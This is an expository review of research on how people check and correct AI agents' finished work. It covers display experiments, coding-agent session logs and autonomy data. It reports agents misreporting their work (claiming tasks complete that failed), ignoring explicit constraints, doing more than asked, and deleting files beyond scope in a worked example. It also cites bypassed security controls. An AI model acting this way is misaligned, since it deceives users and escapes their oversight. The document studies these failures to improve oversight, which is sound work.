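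### Why more logging and more checking are not enough

One way to help users notice what an agent did is to record more of its actions and ask users to look harder. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find faults when they can inspect an agent's work thoroughly. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. For two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and the researchers had told them that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

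Users fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had neglected to check.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
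| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two further faults by other routes.)

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they saw the result that revealed the error but misread it.

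Most of the people who failed here had not worked out what they needed evidence about. The extra evidence in a longer log would not have led them to test a refund, and it would have given them more to read. Python skill helped, but people who often delegated to agents found no more faults than others. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. They did not check more often, but they chose better things to check.

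The results depend heavily on the fault. Participants fixed 8% of cases in one task and 75% in another. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and one participant admitted to trying less hard for that reason.

A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

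### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Mittal and colleagues propose that, after a run, interfaces should show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay. A list of changed files serves the same purpose. A program makes the list by comparing the files before and after the run, so it is correct even if the agent's report is wrong. In the scenario with the unchanged documents, the list would have contradicted the agent's report, and a screenshot of the cart would have shown the croissants. The user could check either one without following the run or reading its log.

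No single kind of evidence covers everything.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | The rule it says it followed | Whatever it got wrong or left out |
| List of changed files | Every edit and deletion in the places it covers | Messages sent, files only read, the reason for a change |
| Screenshots or replay | What a page or program displayed | Changes that never appeared on the screen |

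The record has to cover every place the agent could have changed, including places the user didn't name. For the bookkeeper, it would show 215 files gone from the folder and 125 from the shared drive. A list limited to the folder would be accurate but would omit the colleagues' losses. The record also has to come from a program outside the agent's control, because an agent that chooses its own screenshots can leave out the same things as one that writes its own report.

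Logs are still useful once the user has a specific question, such as whether the agent opened a file it should not have read, as some agents did in AM-Bench. Opening a file changes nothing, so only a record of access would reveal that the agent had done so.

The agent's account is still useful, because a list of missing files does not explain why they are missing. If the agent says it removed invoices dated before the current tax year, the bookkeeper can learn what it took "old" to mean, and a program can check that rule against the dates of the deleted files. Mittal and colleagues did not test whether this kind of evidence helps people notice failures, and the five misread results in the programming study suggest that it won't always be enough.

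### What users change afterwards

Mittal and colleagues also asked survey respondents what they would do about each failure, both immediately and in the longer term. The main longer-term remedies were changing the agent's instructions, which was the most common at 36%, restricting what it may do without permission, and checking its work by hand. People tended to restrict permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority, and to check by hand when it had misreported its work or only appeared to succeed.

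One participant's agent went beyond its task. The participant listed every changed line, discarded all the changes and made the intended fix by hand. They now review such a list each time "rather than trusting the agent's summary". They rated the failure as only slightly serious and were willing to delegate again, so users can rate a failure as mild even when it takes a fair amount of work to repair.

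People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions, while people who had experienced it were more likely to change the instructions or check by hand. Mittal and colleagues think experience makes people more pragmatic, but the two groups were also talking about different failures. The most widely experienced failures included flattery and giving in to the user's mistaken views, which no permission setting can prevent. The rarest included bypassed security controls and leaked data, for which restricting permissions is the obvious remedy.

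The survey did not measure whether any of these remedies worked. New instructions take little effort to write, but they do not make a failure easier to notice, and ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the Reddit posts. If the bookkeeper adds "never touch the shared drive" to the next request, somebody still has to check the drive to see whether the agent obeyed.

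## Displays that help users check finished work

Someone who comes back to a finished job finds a result and a record that is usually too long to read. Designers have tried two ways of shortening the record. A process display summarises the steps the agent took. For the bookkeeper, it might read "searched the folder and the shared drive, deleted 340 files". An outcome display lists the user's requests and marks whether the result meets each one, so the bookkeeper might see "old invoices removed: yes".

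Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues compared the two kinds in three studies at Microsoft Research (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, the research prototype that lets users edit a plan before a run.

### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people who delegate usually want to do something else meanwhile. They had Magentic-UI's ordinary trace: the plan, a description of every action, short summaries and screenshots. They could also edit plans, take over the browser and try again, so a wrong final result was a failure of both the person and the agent.

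| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Mozannar and colleagues appear to have used these same sessions to report how people edited plans, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

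The mistakes were small. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent reached a page with the appetiser section's heading visible but didn't scroll down to read the section. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

The aquarium request was for a family with two adults and children aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. To answer it, the agent has to find the day prices and the price of the passes, and then calculate:

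Saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

The answer is a single dollar amount, and it looks just as complete when the agent has guessed one of the prices. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. A guess that is $5 too high for one child adds $20 to the saving. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

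The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to get them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had said otherwise, so this assumption alone did not make an answer wrong. Under a stricter standard, even the two successful attempts might have counted as failures.

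The assumption seems to have come from the website's layout. On the aquarium's site, visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently treated the family as non-residents. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently treated the family as residents when asked the same question about that museum. Neither request included where the family lived. A user who learned the agent's assumption from one task would have been wrong about the other.

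### When the user's standard changes

Aquarium prices also varied from day to day. Three participants noticed this. One wanted to use the average price, one the highest, and one the weekend price. The request had not specified which to use, and they probably had no preference until they saw the prices.

Other participants changed their requests as results came in. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and some wanted the same information in a different format. When a restaurant's website caused trouble, one person asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. Another noticed that one of the six tuna recipes was missing but decided that five were "probably good enough".

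Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues judged each result against the participant's revised request. This is harder to do in a display, because one that checks results against requirements listed at the start would mark the five recipes as a failure and the average ticket price as a success, whatever the user now thinks. The researchers expect that people will still need to review results even as agents improve. A more capable agent would find the youth price, but it still could not determine which day the family prefers to visit.

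### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer to a question was correct, without running any tasks. They had the full trace and one of three summaries of it. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study.

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Clicking a box opened the screenshot behind it.
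- The citation display was a short paragraph that gave the answer and the reasons for it, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- The specification had two lists. Requirements were conditions that a correct answer must meet, each ticked if the agent had met it. Assumptions were decisions that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership on the basis that the family would bring no guests.

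The researchers wrote all of these by hand, using a technique called Wizard of Oz, which lets a team test a design before building it. They followed the agent's trace even where it was false, so the display ticked any requirement that the trace recorded as met.

Each person judged three answers with each display, two wrong and one right.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Time on wrong answers | Time on all answers |
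|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 min | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 min | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 min | 8.7 min |

The outcome display did best and the process display worst, but each display had its own set of questions, so the specification may have had easier errors. The percentages for wrong answers fit 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so three judgments separate each display from the next. The scoring also differed between sets. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this for both wrong answers in the citation set but for only one of the two in each other set.

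It is also unclear whether the specification itself exposed the errors. People spent longer with it and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display. Some found it confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. The extra searching this required may have helped them find the errors.

Participants liked the specification most of the four options, by a small margin over the citation display, and the full trace least. But the eight who also ranked the options by how well they would support checking put the full trace first.

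### Why a sensible process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another that they would have followed a similar process. Others were reassured that the display gave evidence for every criterion they could think of.

Users can catch a missing step by checking the agent's process. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. But a box labelled "read the reviews" or "find old invoices" looks the same whether the agent did that step well or badly.

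A later experiment with a more detailed process display fits this explanation. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph. The user can open any step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people who regularly used agents reviewed some runs with only a chat window and the results, and others with the graph as well. They judged 7 of 23 runs correctly without the graph and 15 of 23 with it, though the gain depended on the error.

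| Error in the run | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Nothing wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the list of old reviews but did not use it to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

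The first two errors change the shape of the graph. One participant saw two branches and said there should have been three. The fictional place doesn't change the shape, because the agent did check where each candidate lived but got one wrong. The bookkeeper's shared drive would appear in such a graph as an extra branch, while the misreading of "old" would be hidden in a step that looks normal.

Every run in this experiment contained an error, so a display that only made people more suspicious would also have raised the scores. Wu and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the graph would lead someone to reject good work. They compared the graph with a chat window, not with an outcome display, so their finding doesn't contradict the flowchart's poor results at Microsoft.

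The recordings suggest that people should use such a display to compare sources, such as the request and the output. Participants who compared sources judged 17 of 23 runs correctly. Those who looked only at the output got 1 of 10 right, and the two who looked only at the graph both got it wrong. Participants chose how to check, so part of this difference may be because more careful people chose to compare sources.

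### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the Microsoft team combined the most promising parts of the earlier displays. The new version kept the full trace and added the two lists from the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the text and screenshot for it and highlighted the relevant part. The researchers again wrote the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account.

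Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| Average | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time, when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1–7), when they caught a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
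| Confidence, when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence, when they accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes, using a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average time with the new display, M₀ is the average time with the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual times vary. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after the correction and is negative because people took less time with the new display. By the usual convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

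On this scale, the effect on accuracy was 0.18, below the threshold for a small effect. The effect on confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer was 0.85, the largest in the study.

If anything, the accuracy figure overstates the display's benefit. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display and the same number with the ordinary trace. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display.

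The change in confidence matters more than its size suggests, because with the new display, confidence was no longer a sign of whether an accepted answer was right. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were clearly more confident when it was right (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6), so a user who felt unsure would have had some reason to look again. With the new display, confidence averaged 4.7 when the answer was right and 4.8 when it was wrong.

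The researchers acknowledge that the green ticks may be part of the reason. A tick suggests that something has been checked, but these only repeated what the agent had said about itself. Participants also tended to check easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and the error was elsewhere. One reasoned that the result must be correct because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

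### The same pattern in other displays

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a quite different display in *HANSEL* and got similar results. They examined 96 web agent runs by hand and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered to the answer. Their system therefore picks out the web pages the answer depends on and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one run, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched the neighbouring city of Highland Park. The user can see the wrong place name on the page and correct it there without setting up the rest of the search again.

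Fourteen people from a university each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with a display of the answer and its source links. Both versions included the list of steps. When participants reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where the agent had been wrong, participants gave the right answer in 68% of cases with HANSEL and 61% without, a difference of two answers out of 28.

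HANSEL's confidence scores are less worrying than Microsoft's because Zhang and colleagues do not report them separately for right and wrong answers. But they saw some people accept an answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions. Their system also works automatically, so hand-made displays cannot fully explain the pattern.

The clearest evidence that an explanation can make people worse at catching errors comes from *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment on a simpler task. In it, 162 people checked facts that an AI system had extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

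| Help provided | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 s |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 s |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 s |

Careful checkers would have accepted about 70% of the answers. Judging by the first two columns of figures, people with the AI explanation caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 74% for people with the whole article and 81% for people with the three paragraphs. This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy because most answers were right, so accepting nearly everything lowers accuracy only a little. All three groups were equally confident.

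The explanations were unusually slanted because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer. They told participants, however, that a different AI would check each answer and report whether it seemed correct. The result therefore doesn't show that all explanations are harmful, and explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm. But the slanted explanations resemble an agent's report on its own work, which users may mistake for a check when it is really a defence of that work.

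These findings make speed and confidence poor grounds for choosing a display. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden fault had spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for people who missed one, but their confidence hardly differed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught the fault. The sixteen people who caught one fault and missed another rated their checking almost a full point higher, out of 5, on the one they caught. A review screen might therefore be more useful if it asked users what they checked rather than how sure they are.

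### What twelve employees can show

Twelve people are enough to show that a problem exists. Ten of twelve attempts at an ordinary question about ticket prices ended in a wrong answer, so the ordinary trace is inadequate for that question, whatever the exact rate would be among other users. Small studies are also good for finding reasons, and several participants independently gave the sensible process as their reason.

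They are much less useful for deciding between two displays. In the third study, participants judged 24 wrong answers with each version. If the judgments are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference in errors caught is roughly 28 percentage points either way. The new display could therefore have been much better or much worse than the trace without the difference showing up in the results.

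The published intervals are just as wide. For the time saved in finding errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. For the added confidence in wrong answers, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals may be too narrow, because they treat answers from the same person as if they came from different people. The HANSEL result, from participants who included law, business and journalism students, makes it more likely that the gains in speed and confidence are real.

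The participants were technology employees, who read traces more easily than most people, so other users might miss more errors. Participants also knew they were being tested, and many redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. They might not bother to do this at home, and one admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

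A more important limit for vague instructions is that participants worked on other people's questions, which had fixed answers. A participant who read "assumes the family lives outside Washington" could not check that against a real family's circumstances. Several said the list of assumptions would be more useful in daily life than in the study, and three disagreed with assumptions they could not change. The experiment therefore tested whether the display helps people find factual errors. It provides little evidence on whether the display helps people notice that an agent has misread their own request, which is where a list of assumptions ought to help most.

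### A list of assumptions for the invoices

After the bookkeeper's agent has finished, a display of this kind might look as follows, with the same invented numbers as before.

| Type | What the display says | What the bookkeeper can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Old invoices cleared out: met | Nothing, because it repeats the request |
| Assumption | "Old" means dated before 1 January 2026. 28 of the deleted invoices were unpaid. | The agent used the wrong rule |
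| Assumption | "Clear out" means delete, not archive. | The files are not in the archive |
| Assumption | The shared drive is included. 125 of the 340 files came from there. | Colleagues have lost files |

The line stating the requirement is dangerous because it is true by the agent's definition, and its tick would reassure the bookkeeper before they read the rest. A safer design would tick only what a program had checked against the files, and would leave a requirement unticked if it depended on a word the agent had interpreted.

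As in a preview, the display should show each assumption's consequence beside it, because the rule for "old" seems reasonable to the bookkeeper until they see the 28 unpaid invoices. Participants in the third study also asked for a way to edit the assumptions and have the changes affect the agent's work.

Researchers at Microsoft wrote the list of assumptions themselves. An agent that never noticed that "old" was ambiguous will not list it as an assumption, so a real product would need a second system to read the finished work and find the choices that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well eight current models can do this. They took 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, cut off each record before the objection, and asked the models which decision the user should check.

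The best average score for matching the decision was 0.52 out of 1, and even the best models pointed to a relevant piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. Those results came with a method that groups the evidence by activity before the model reads it, which helped in most cases. Without that method, three of the models found relevant evidence in 67% of the shortest third of records and 42% of the longest third. The list would therefore be least reliable for long runs, when users need it most because the full record takes the most time to read.

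In another test, Sun and colleagues deleted requirements from complete software specifications and asked models to identify the behaviour that was no longer specified. This task is similar to finding the gaps in a vague request. The best score was 0.56, on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false ones. A display built this way today would probably leave out many assumptions. Two participants in the Microsoft study grew suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty, but a bookkeeper who saw two sensible assumptions might not suspect that the agent had made a third.

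Users may also overlook an assumption even when the display lists it. *MUSE* (2026) describes a system that warns people about mistakes by data science agents. Unchecked assumptions about how the data was organised made up 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes, yet warnings about interpreting the data attracted less attention than other kinds. Users revised the work after two of these warnings and asked a question about one.

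The bookkeeper's display might therefore do better to put the 28 unpaid invoices before the definition of "old".

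## How users correct agents in recorded sessions

Participants in the display experiments mostly checked answers to other people's questions, and they knew researchers were testing them. Session logs avoid both problems because they record what people typed while working on their own projects and what the agent did in response. The large public collections used here come from programming, where some developers publish their sessions along with their code.

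A log consists of turns, each made up of one message from the user and everything the agent does in response before it stops. Pushback is a message that corrects or rejects what the agent just did, or reports a failure in it. An interruption is when the user stops the agent before it finishes its turn. Both appear in the log, but users can also deal with a bad result in ways that aren't recorded.

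| What the bookkeeper does | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Writes "by old I meant paid" | A correction |
| Stops the agent after 40 deletions | An interruption |
| Restores the unpaid invoices by hand | Nothing |
| Gives up on the agent | A session that ends early, or no session at all |
| Never notices that unpaid invoices are gone | A finished job and no complaint |

Silent corrections seem to be common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the code agents wrote with the code users finally saved to their projects. Users deleted about 30% of the agents' lines themselves. In a sample of 100 such deletions, the code did not reappear in any form in 92. Not every deletion corrects a mistake, but users can make any of them without mentioning it in the conversation.

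Abandoned work is harder to count, because a user who throws away all of the agent's work usually doesn't publish the session. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73. If unpublished, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 59.

### Pushback on almost half of prompts

SWE-chat collects sessions from developers who work in public and have installed Entire, a tool that saves an agent's sessions alongside the code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user prompts. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of prompts and interrupted 4.5% of turns. The two counts do not overlap, so users objected in some way about half the time. Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns.

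A language model sorted the pushback into three kinds.

| Kind | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or redirects the agent | The user points out a data field the agent has overlooked |
| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work | The user reverts the agent's changes and asks for a completely different approach |
| Failure report | Says that the result does not work | The agent reports a fix, and the user sends a screenshot of the feature still broken |

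Pushback does not always mean that the agent made a mistake. The model had instructions to count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction. It was to count "change the button color to blue" as ordinary progress, even though the user may have expected a blue button from the start. The bookkeeper's "actually, archive them instead" would count as a correction whether the bookkeeper had always meant that or had just thought of it.

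The labels are also rough. The model agreed with human experts about whether a message was pushback on 79 of 100 test messages. If all of its errors were in one direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably run in both directions, so a true rate near half is plausible, but the labels aren't accurate enough to support a figure as precise as 45.7%.

Pushback also depends on what users can see. Users pushed back in 74% of messages about the look and behaviour of user interfaces. Agents may make more mistakes in that work, but a misplaced button is also much easier to spot than a wrong formula.

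Interruptions are rarer and don't always fix a run that has gone wrong. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted and resent the request word for word, apparently seeing nothing wrong with it.

Other users interrupt before the agent has changed anything. Presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all actions in the collection, but it was Claude Code's last action before 14.7% of interruptions. These users had read enough of the plan to know they wanted something else.

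### The vague requester

Baumann and colleagues also had a model classify the user in each session as one of four types. An expert nitpicker keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's work precisely. A vague requester gives broad instructions, leaves most decisions to the agent and does not correct it in detail. A mind changer changes the goal partway through. The fourth type, "other", covers sessions that fit none of these.

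Expert nitpickers were the most common type of user. They accounted for 36.7% of sessions even when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

These types cannot show whether vague requests lead to more corrections, because a vague requester by definition makes few detailed corrections. Someone who typed "clear out the old invoices" and then sent three exact corrections would probably count as an expert nitpicker, while someone who typed the same words and accepted the result would count as a vague requester. The person who accepted the result may not have noticed the missing files.

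The types describe sessions better than they describe users. Baumann and colleagues assigned each user the type that fitted most of their sessions. That type matched an individual session about three quarters of the time.

### Specifying the task along the way

Many developers never write a complete request at any point. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, examined 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something new. Another 24.8% adjusted or refined existing work, and 7.2% redirected the assistant when its output ran but missed what the user wanted. (A message could count in more than one group.)

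Developers' first messages averaged 1,003 characters and their later ones 499. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer. One reads, in full, "Nope, still gray." The assistant can use this correction only because the earlier conversation shows what was supposed to change colour.

Some of these revisions correct a misunderstanding. Others follow from a change in the project, as when a developer adds a field to one part of a program and asks the assistant to update the rest. Tang and colleagues call the whole pattern progressive specification, because users work out and state their requirements in response to the assistant's output. On this view, some of what SWE-chat counts as pushback is how people write the specification.

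Progressive specification suits work that is easy to revise. A developer loses little by seeing a gray button before asking for another colour. It suits the bookkeeper's task less well, because the agent's first attempt deletes 340 files before the bookkeeper can correct it.

The developers often had to ask the assistant what it had done. One wrote "is your task finished?" and another told it to write its changes in a file so that they could keep track. *Programming by Chat* attributes this to histories that are too long and dense to inspect. The exported logs omit many clicks, such as those to reject an edit or cancel a response, so they understate how often developers refused a result.

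### What users object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what the agent had done wrong each time. They used 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, taken from the same source as *Programming by Chat* and from the April release of SWE-chat. The three studies therefore share many sessions, so any agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

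A language model read each session and listed the episodes in which the agent departed from what the user had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the user objected. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | It kept asking for confirmation after the user had told it not to |
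| Misread what the user meant | 27.0% | Asked for pagination, it built a page that scrolls without end |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | It said that ten of ten tasks were complete, and the feature then failed in use |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | It blamed outdated settings for an error in the code |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.2% | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, it changed the format |
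| Ran a command that could not work | 2.9% | It used a form of command that the user's system does not accept |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes belong to several groups.)

Underspecified instructions accounted for 44.1% of the episodes in which the agent misread the user. In one case, the user asked only "could we paginate?" The agent added endless scrolling, a defensible reading, and called it pagination. The user discovered the difference only when they looked for a next-page button, found none, and asked how to get to the next page.

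Vague wording that led to a misreading therefore accounts for about 12% of all episodes, far fewer than broken constraints do. More precise instructions might prevent some of the pushback in these logs but not most of it. The 12% is uncertain because causes are hard to judge from a conversation. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' on 72 of 100 episodes, and the experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time before discussing their differences. The figure also leaves out every unstated assumption that the user missed or fixed without comment. Users may object less often to a plausible reading of a vague word than to a broken explicit rule, which is easier to point out.

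The rate of false self-reports depends heavily on the definition. The share reported by Tang and colleagues works out to about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, including cases where an agent announced a fix that the user found didn't work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which the research group Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A mistaken report of success and an exaggerated one leave the user with the same problem, but a researcher may count only one of them.

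Counts of corrections vary just as widely. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, where developers type instructions to an agent in a terminal, and 13 per 100 in code editors. In SWE-chat, which supplied most of those command-line sessions, users push back in 46 of every 100 prompts. One episode can contain several angry messages, and Tang and colleagues dropped anything they could not support with quotations. They also looked for departures by the agent, so a user who changed their mind should not count. The lower figures are better for judging agents, while the higher one is a better measure of how much of a user's time goes on redirecting them.

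### Whether the pushback worked

Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the user pushed back, but only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution in the log. The 91.49% figure therefore doesn't establish that pushback works nine times out of ten, or that agents need a human to correct nine out of ten mistakes.

| What the log shows | Episodes | Share of all episodes |
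|---|---|---|
| No visible resolution | 14,614 | 90.67% |
| The agent fixed the problem after pushback | 1,376 | 8.54% |
| The user took over | 83 | 0.51% |
| The agent corrected itself | 45 | 0.28% |

The 91.49% is 1,376 divided by the 1,504 episodes in the last three rows. As a share of all episodes, it is 8.54%.

Many of the 14,614 episodes in the top row probably ended well, and in others the user may have given up or repaired the code by hand. Users whose problem has been fixed usually move on to the next task without saying so. In *Programming by Chat*, only 2.7% of messages confirmed that something had worked.

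The bottom row is small partly because of how Tang and colleagues built the collection. They did not count a case as an episode if the agent fixed its own mistake before the user objected, so the data cannot show how often agents catch their own errors. The collection also undercounts users who took over, since they appear only if they told the agent.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the mistake made extra work for the user and reduced their trust but didn't damage the code or any other system. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. The damage may have been mild partly because the users in these logs noticed the problem and said so, while mistakes that nobody noticed had longer to spread.

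After a session with at least one episode, the next session on the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. This doesn't prove that agents forgot users' corrections, because some projects and users may have more difficulties than others.

### What changed over fourteen months

Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Wrong diagnoses, faulty code and unrequested extra work came to make up a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and false self-reports made up a larger share.

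Part of the fall in the overall rate comes from a change in how people used agents. Command-line sessions became more common during the period, and they have fewer episodes per message than editor sessions, so the rate would have fallen somewhat even if no agent had improved. The mix of episodes also differs, with broken constraints making up 49% on the command line and 32% in editors, and false self-reports making up 27% on the command line and 20% in editors.

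When Tang and colleagues examined the two settings separately, broken constraints still rose clearly in both. The rise in false self-reports was not statistically significant in either, so it may reflect the move to the command line more than any change in how agents report their work. The share of misread intent fell overall, but not within either setting. Agents seem to have become better programmers over these months without misreadings becoming a smaller part of users' complaints.

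Broken constraints made up a growing share of a falling total, so agents did not necessarily break more of them. The trend was measured only through April 2026, before the current models were released.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic has logs of every interactive Claude Code session, including those that developers would never publish. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used these logs to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

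Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it runs, so the agent rarely goes far enough wrong to need interrupting. Experienced users let it run and step in when something looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the rise is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention.

The interruption rate is weaker evidence that users supervise well, because it measures how often they stepped in, not how often they should have. Users provided missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The comparison is also at least partly between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was using the product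 several times a day and may have differed from other users from the start.

In February, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and users had to choose to let it run without asking. Anthropic reports that by June, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In August, the company made its automatic check the default for most individual and team plans. New users on those plans now start out supervising the way experienced users did, but without their practice at judging when to step in.

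### The conflict over how often agents ask

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. SWE-chat found the opposite, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising. They compared only Claude Code sessions, so a difference between products does not explain it. Interruption rates are fairly similar in the two sources, so the discrepancy is mainly in how often Claude Code asks questions.

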